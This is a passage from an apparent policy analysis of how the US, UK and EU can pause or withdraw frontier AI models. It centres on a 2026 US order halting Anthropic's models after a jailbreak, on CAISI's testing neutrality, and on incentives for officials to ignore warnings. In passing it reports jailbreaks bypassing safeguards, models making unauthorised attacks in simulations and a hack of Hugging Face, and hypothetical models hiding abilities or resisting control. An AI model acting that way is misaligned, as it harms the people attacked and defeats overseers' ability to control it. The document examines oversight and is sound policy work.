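Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Its summary includes no scores or description of the tests. If the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order. If officials had received a similar assessment on the Friday morning, they might have requested a fix within a week instead of ordering a shutdown.

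On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, the public version, which makes sense if the main worry is who the users are. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

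Anthropic's announcement and Lutnick's letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters described, contain these terms:

- The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
- Anthropic will give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
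- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.
- It will look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols for future ones, and report malicious activity.
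- Commerce may reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies to one technique that the company had trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a new jailbreak. The extra false alarms are roughly what Moussouris had predicted, since a request to repair code looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

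The reserved power is very broad. "Should circumstances change" could cover a new jailbreak, a new president or a new quarrel, and the reported terms include no test that would protect Anthropic from a second letter. The company itself wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on four things:

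1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
4. how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion and, because of its manual steps, fairly low on the third. Such a scale would have helped on 12 June. It would help more if an institute did the scoring, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models or compete with companies that do.

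### The order as a test of the idea

The case is good evidence that a government can stop a model quickly. Users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic complied, though it called the order disproportionate. The order worked because the weights were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company could stop serving the model.

The order mainly paused the models' release. It also restricted internal use, because foreign employees lost access and many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad, but American staff could keep using the models. It didn't forbid training, and by September Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.1.

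The order also followed no published threshold. The closest thing to one was the anonymous official's remark to Axios, the day after the order, that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tried suggests that the company was right. An institute can't decide which models to stop by using a test that every model fails.

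The choice of target also raises questions, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon when the letter arrived. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that anyone who linked the order to those disputes was wrong. He may be right, since Fable 5 was the most capable model on general sale and Amazon's warning was real. But no one published a comparison with rival models under the same test, so outsiders have no good way to check.

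The order did affect at least one rival. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but it complied without an order. One person told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a "de-facto licensing regime." An informal industry-wide pause on releases may therefore be easier to get than the statutes suggest, but I am much less confident about a pause on training. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of sales, while a company asked to leave its chips idle for six months would have far more reason to go to court.

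The stop ended because Anthropic had a specific problem to fix. It could train a classifier against a known technique, and CAISI could check the result. If a future alarm concerned a model that hid its abilities or resisted its developer's control, nobody would know what to build in two weeks, or what test would prove it worked. Lutnick, a political appointee, would presumably still decide when to restart.

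Foreign governments had no say in any of this, although their citizens also lost access to the models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". UK AISI had found more serious weaknesses in Fable 5 than the one that prompted the order, but it did not get to test the next version before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

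## What British and European authorities can order

On 30 November 2026, UK AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the British Prime Minister on the growing risks of advanced AI. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

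Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He could do little more, because no British law obliges anyone to act on the institute's conclusions and ministers have no power designed to stop a frontier model. The European Commission has had such a power since August, but it has far fewer people to test models than the institute does.

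### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Such a law would have secured the institute's access to models, but would not necessarily have given it the power to stop one.

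The UK's AI safety bill was repeatedly delayed. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, warned that ministers might be delaying it to stay close to the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). A witness later told a UK Parliament committee of a rumour that the consultation on the bill would also start late. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", which the witness thought too narrow. That limit would matter less for a pause, which is mostly meant to stop unfinished models. In December 2025 a minister still told MPs only that the government's approach to AI laws would "balance growth and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Safety*).

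Parliament has since become more insistent. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with teeth, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Three of them bear directly on a pause:

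- no statutory power to get access to models
- too little control over training and internal use
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The committee noted that UK AISI "is not a regulator". The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Under that plan, ministers would order any pause, based on the institute's findings.

Burnham's announcements on 30 November included a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to negotiate an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but no AI bill. For now, the institute's access depends partly on diplomacy. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep that access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

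### What ministers could use now

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers their broadest powers. They can make emergency regulations when an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by cutting off energy, money, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or confiscating property such as chips. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

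The emergency must be happening or about to happen, the need for action must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. A model operating out of control in the electricity network would clearly qualify, but a worrying laboratory test result probably wouldn't unless the institute could explain why serious damage was likely within days or weeks. Ministers have also been reluctant to use the Act. In 2020 they asked Parliament for a new law to deal with Covid-19 instead.

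Ministers could use emergency regulations to shut a data centre in Britain. They could perhaps also forbid staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters to work on a training run, even if the chips were abroad, but their American colleagues could continue it.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a transaction, or attach conditions to it, if it gives someone control of a company or asset in a way that threatens national security. Assets include software and technical know-how, so ministers might stop a British firm from selling a model's weights. But the Act doesn't apply to a company training its own model, because the company isn't acquiring anything. Ministers also can't use the Act to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it reaches back only to November 2020.

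Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service in Britain. The Act deals with illegal content and the protection of children, mainly on search engines and services where users share material. It may cover a chatbot, but the ability to hack does not by itself break the Act's rules.

Data protection law has already interrupted some training. In June 2024 Meta delayed training its models on British users' public posts after the Information Commissioner's Office raised concerns, then went ahead a few months later with changes. The regulator can act against foreign companies that handle British people's data, which gives this law a longer reach than the others. However, it can object only to the misuse of personal data, so a developer could satisfy it by removing that data and continuing to train.

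None of these laws would let ministers stop a training run in Texas. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that most advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain may get some new powers from a bill on the cyber defences of essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents on 19 October 2026, but it would need secondary legislation and an industry consultation before it had much effect.

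Accounts of the amendment differ. Narayan had said a week earlier that the government wanted near misses reported and incidents properly understood. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. For example, a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company relied on its model.

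If Smith is right, Britain would gain a legal route to some of the access it now has to negotiate for. This would be a large change for UK AISI, although a duty to test a model is weaker than a duty to stop it.

Other amendments would go further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency", according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the clause is aimed at catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

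A shutdown power would be useful against a model running out of control on British servers. It would do much less against a developer whose servers are abroad, and it could backfire if companies moved their computing out of Britain in response. The government hasn't said it accepts the idea. Its 30 November summary of the bill, which had still not passed, mentioned incident reports within 24 hours and tougher fines, but no shutdown power.

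### How the EU can take a model off its market

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models passed some time ago. Developers of systemic-risk models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

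The route from a suspicion to a removal runs as follows:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The office can also start without one.
2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
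3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to take the model away from those who already have it.
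5. **Fines (Article 101).** A developer that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 says that the Commission may "request" these measures, so their force comes from the threat of a fine. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.2 billion. That is less than two months of its European revenue, which is about €670 million a month. If the developer expected a longer ban, it might make more money by paying the fine and continuing to sell. Open defiance would also bring further fines and make customers nervous, but 3% is a fairly modest deterrent for a company that thinks it is in a race.

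The procedure is also slower than an American export control letter. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. If the Commission had given notice on Monday 7 December 2026, that period alone would have run until 21 December. The Commission can skip this period if the matter is too urgent to wait, though the developer could then challenge that claim of urgency in the EU's courts.

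The powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) both reported the start. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, caused some confusion because it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the date for general-purpose models.

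No restriction, withdrawal, recall or fine against a general-purpose model appears to have followed by early December. The Commission may have sent requests for information, which it can do privately. It had at least one reason to do so after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

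Staffing may be one reason for caution. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. UK AISI has a much larger team and a longer testing record, so a developer would find its evidence hard to dismiss, though it could legally ignore it. The developer would have to comply with the Commission, but could more easily attack an evaluation by a small unit that had never taken a model off the market. The Commission has the right to appoint outside experts, which could make its evaluations more credible if it found good ones quickly.

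### Removals from one market, or a pause for everyone

The AI Act is better suited to removing models than to pausing an industry. Each evaluation covers one model, and each measure binds that model's developer. The Commission could open cases against five developers on the same day, but the same 36 people would have to collect evidence about each one.

The Act mostly does not cover training, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A model that a company uses only internally generally does not count as being on the market. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the exemption for development makes that less certain. A developer could fully obey a withdrawal order, lose its European customers and keep training a stronger model in the United States.

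Two other provisions give the EU some influence earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be well before training ends. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice that lets them demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter commits them to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the Commission probably could not overrule that judgement for an unreleased model on American servers.

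How far a European order would spread depends on how much developers need the European market. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Companies can evidently do without European customers for a while. But most releases weren't delayed, so companies would presumably give up something to avoid a long ban.

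A settlement may be the most promising route to a wider pause. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the AI Office can negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. If several developers faced removal of their models at once, each might offer to withhold models above a stated level of ability until their safeguards passed a test. This would amount to an industry-wide pause on releases in Europe. The pause would become global only if the companies also chose to withhold those models elsewhere, and a developer with a rival close behind would be reluctant to do that.

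## Neutrality and the mandate to help the home industry win

Any finding that leads to a pause will hurt some companies more than others, and those hurt most will look for signs that the institute favoured someone. In CAISI's case they will find them easily, because the same Commerce Department document gave it the jobs of testing American models and helping American AI to dominate.

### What neutral testing would look like

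An institute could reasonably call its findings neutral if it met four conditions:

- It publishes its criteria before it has any results, including the test, the threshold and the settings.
- It runs the same tests on every developer's models.
- Nobody who decides the result gains or loses by it.
- A company that loses can check the reasons, either by rerunning the tests or through a reviewer who can see the secret parts.

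NIST would already be familiar with this, since it accredits other organizations' laboratories under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The standard forbids laboratories from letting commercial, financial or other pressures compromise their impartiality.

"The same tests" could mean that the institute gives every model identical software and an identical budget, or that it gives each model the tools it works best with. Identical tools put a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to work in its developer's own software, even though they look fairer. Giving each model its best tools is the better way to test for a danger threshold, because a serious attacker would use them. The institute would then have to show that it tried equally hard with each model.

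The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing American models fails the first condition. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September 2026, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

### What the institutes have been told to do

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would instead "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would test both American and foreign systems, but would search only adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence".

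CAISI was also meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty is hard to reconcile with calling a pause. If CAISI reported that an American model was dangerous, the European Commission could cite the report as evidence for restricting the model, which is the kind of foreign regulation CAISI is supposed to resist.

Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had continued. Both readings fit the statement, which kept the testing but changed its purpose.

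The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Its instruction to publish evaluations applies to those of Chinese models, particularly on whether they repeat Communist Party talking points.

Britain's change was milder. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that UK AISI would focus on serious security risks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. This did not require the institute to help British companies win, but the government advertised the change as a way to "unleash" economic growth and announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

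The institute's parent department wants services and investment from the companies the institute tests. The OpenAI memorandum covers the use of OpenAI's models in public services and possible investment in British data centres. In January 2026 the department chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website. A minister who receives an alarming report about Anthropic may therefore also be Anthropic's customer.

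The companies also have influence because they control access to their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers the September episode, which Washington was behind, but a company annoyed by a finding could also keep its models from UK AISI.

So far these ties don't seem to have silenced the institute. It published reports of Mythos 5's attacks on real people and GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations long after the government had signed agreements with both developers. But neither report took a product off the market, so the companies had less reason to pressure ministers than they would during a pause.

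### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models are the best evidence of how it tests when its political superiors want a particular result. The first evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

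Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The test results don't establish the second claim, and a tester that wanted to look neutral would not have let a cabinet secretary make it in the press release.

Hartford, the harshest critic, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes uncensored models, so he has a stake too. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. His complaint about bias is stronger. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, but he saw no equivalent test of whether American models repeat American government narratives.

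Hartford also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks, which nobody outside CAISI can reproduce. Secrecy is useful because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking the result. CAISI could at least publish questions when it retires them.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 drew more technical criticism. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In this method, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the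 tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of this gap. The published scores support this. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on those three, which cover hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another language, and by an average of 4 points on the other six. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and two of the three benchmarks were the only ones in their areas, so the three made up about half of V4's result.

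That weighting is defensible because the best models score nearly 100% on the mathematics tests, which therefore can't show much of a gap, and because DeepSeek could not have trained on the private software test. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. But it estimated V4's hacking score from only a subset of the tasks, and Brand and Lambert object that it ran all the models in simple, generic software. They disagree about which way this affects the comparison; Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

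Other measures show a smaller gap. Brand and Lambert put it at three to seven months on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, though it compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that another independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI's shows a widening one. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the estimate by several months, though none of this proves that CAISI slanted its test.

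CAISI has also published results that its superiors can't have wanted. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's for 35% less, but by May 2026 its tests showed that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 it reported a mathematics score slightly above GPT-5's for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

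CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most even-handed report in the series. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, about level with an American model from six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from four months earlier. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which a tester trying to make the model look bad would have left out. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower.

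The comparison of safeguards is less equal. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its paid service. The test fairly shows what someone gets by downloading the weights, but it is poor evidence that Z.ai takes less care than OpenAI.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. On 41 tasks that involve building an attack on the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 tasks, a gap far too large to be luck. K3 also took over a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI has no mission to make American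 models look good, so its involvement makes the result more credible than if CAISI had published it alone.

### Whether American models get the same treatment

In late 2024, before its mandate changed, CAISI published full reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, it has mostly published results for American models as a comparison for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report gives separate scores for three named American models, but Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 comparison set K3's 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for "unnamed" American models. Moonshot can't check that comparison without knowing which models were used.

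Reports on Chinese models continued after the White House reportedly gave an instruction in June to stop publishing. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments are both dated July.

CAISI has handled flaws in an American product more discreetly. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which the company had already fixed. This difference is reasonable, because security researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it, and nobody can repair the copies of DeepSeek that people have already downloaded. But an institute can't wait until a company is comfortable before it announces a finding that triggers a pause.

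Another federal body has shown that the government can publish bad news about the whole home industry. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and has no duty to promote AI, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their safeguards did not stop investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

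The GAO's tests wouldn't work as a trigger for a pause. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, and labelled them Platforms A to D. The random assignment avoided favouritism, but the four platforms didn't all take the same test, and the public summary doesn't show which letter stands for which company.

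### Who gains from a pause

A pause that binds only American companies helps Chinese ones, because customers can switch quickly. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that Mozilla's technology chief moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy.

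Whether American developers would still lead after a pause depends on how far ahead they were when it began. If they stopped training for six months while Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, an eight-month lead, which CAISI estimated in May, would shrink to two months, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit.

A large estimate of the American lead makes American industry look good, but it also suggests that the US could pause without falling behind. An official who wanted to block a pause would therefore prefer a small estimate. CAISI should keep publishing its estimate on a regular schedule, so that nobody can adjust it once a pause is under discussion.

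A pause may also reduce the American lead by less than this calculation suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If a third of that progress depends on new American releases, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by four months, not six. Chinese progress would slow only after a delay, because Chinese developers could keep extracting capabilities from the models already on sale.

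A pause aimed only at the leading developer helps its competitors, including the American ones. The leader will usually reach even a neutral threshold first, so an unequal effect is not evidence that the test is biased. The leader will still complain of bias, and a government that has just quarrelled with it, as Washington had with Anthropic before the June order, will find the complaint hard to answer.

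A body charged with national success has different incentives depending on whose model is dangerous. If the model is Chinese, reporting the danger does the home industry no harm and may win it customers. If one American company has crossed the threshold, its American rivals can serve its customers, so the country loses little. If all the American companies are close to the threshold, reporting the danger could end the country's lead, so the temptation to find nothing is strongest. Such a body will therefore tend to prefer a narrow pause to an industry-wide one, even when the danger is shared.

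Losing the lead would do real harm, and someone in government ought to weigh that harm, but not during the test. For example, a pause might be worth ordering if the danger is at least 30% likely. If losing the lead doubles the harm done by the pause, the danger has to be at least 60% likely. A president can defend that higher bar in public. But if CAISI's staff quietly apply it and report that they found no serious danger, the president never learns that the risk was 40%.

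### Can one body do both jobs?

The main argument for a competitiveness mandate is that it may keep the testers employed. In his June letter, Senator Budd defended the centre partly because its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". A Republican senator might have been less eager to defend a body whose only job was to find reasons to stop American companies. The mandate may also make CAISI's warnings more persuasive, because officials who want American companies to win are more likely to believe colleagues who want the same thing.

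Honest testing can serve the home industry too. A hospital or a foreign government has more reason to buy an American model if the American tester has a reputation for reporting the faults it finds. But that reputation takes years to build, and a company facing a pause next week will care more about the pause than about the tester's reputation.

Security agencies have long combined jobs that conflict. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American systems. Much of its protective work is good, but combining the two jobs has harmed NIST. In 2006 NIST published an NSA-promoted method for generating random numbers. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a secret way to break it. In 2013 press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had done so, and NIST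 withdrew the method in 2014. Outsiders could warn of the weakness early because NIST had published the method in full, which is a strong argument for letting them check an institute's tests as well.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a closer parallel, because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics complained for years that it favored promotion over regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry.

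## Political override and who gets the blame

Separating promotion from safety, as Congress did with nuclear power, removes one source of pressure on an institute, but the institute still answers to a minister or president. During 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department intervened in CAISI's leadership, its publications and its chain of command. CAISI never announced a finding that a model was too dangerous, so they didn't overrule one. But the same officials would receive such a finding, and they may have more to lose by acting on it than by ignoring it.

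### What CAISI's superiors did in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out within four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The company was then in court with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Commerce's account, which is that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided on someone else. It picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term.

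The Post's explanation looks more likely than Commerce's. There is a reasonable argument against letting a former Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's models, but the usual solution is to keep him out of those cases, and nobody at Commerce seems to have made the argument in public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions that CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, so having worked at a frontier developer was not disqualifying in itself.

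In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The halt was to last while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409, and it came amid worry that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak but a weak reason to withhold a model's overall score. Some administration officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

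Senator Budd's objection, in a letter of 26 June, was mostly about competitiveness (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also argued that open findings help outside researchers, and he supported the NSA's role. He did not argue that testers should be free to publish results their superiors dislike. As a Republican writing to a Republican White House, he may have judged that the commercial argument would be more persuasive.

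The halt was never complete, since CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models appeared in July. But in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both topics.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had called him the next director and mentioned no end date. Khanna's letter describes both Burns and Fall as ousted by the White House. That fits the reporting on Burns, but for Fall it is only a suspicion. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took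 over as acting head.

Meanwhile, control of CAISI had been moving towards the White House. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

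Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will soften or change findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders think that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June stop, and Transformer found that its results had little influence on a decision that officials took on thin evidence. Testers who worked more closely with the White House might at least be heard. But an informal reporting line leaves a poor record of who received a warning, and it depends on who holds which job. Cairncross was no longer in his post by 19 November, and Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, reports conflicting accounts of whether he left willingly.

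### The arithmetic of blame

An honest, competent official may still ignore a good warning if a false alarm would hurt the official about as much as a missed danger, even though the missed danger would be far worse for everyone else.

Let *F* be the cost to the official of a false alarm, in lost reputation, votes or employment, and *M* the cost to the official of a miss. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, calling a pause has an expected personal cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected personal cost of *pM*. A purely self-interested official calls the pause only when *pM* is larger, which means when

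*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If we put society's losses into the same formula, it gives the threshold that would be best for society. The numbers below are illustrative, and only the ratio of *F* to *M* matters in each row.

| Whose costs | *F* | *M* | Pause if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| An official who expects equal blame for either error | 10 | 10 | 50% |
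| The same official, with a half chance of having left before the disaster | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| An official who has rejected a published warning | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Suppose the chance of danger is 20%. On average, society then loses 200 from waiting (20% of 1,000) and 8 from a pause (80% of 10), but the official in the second row still waits.

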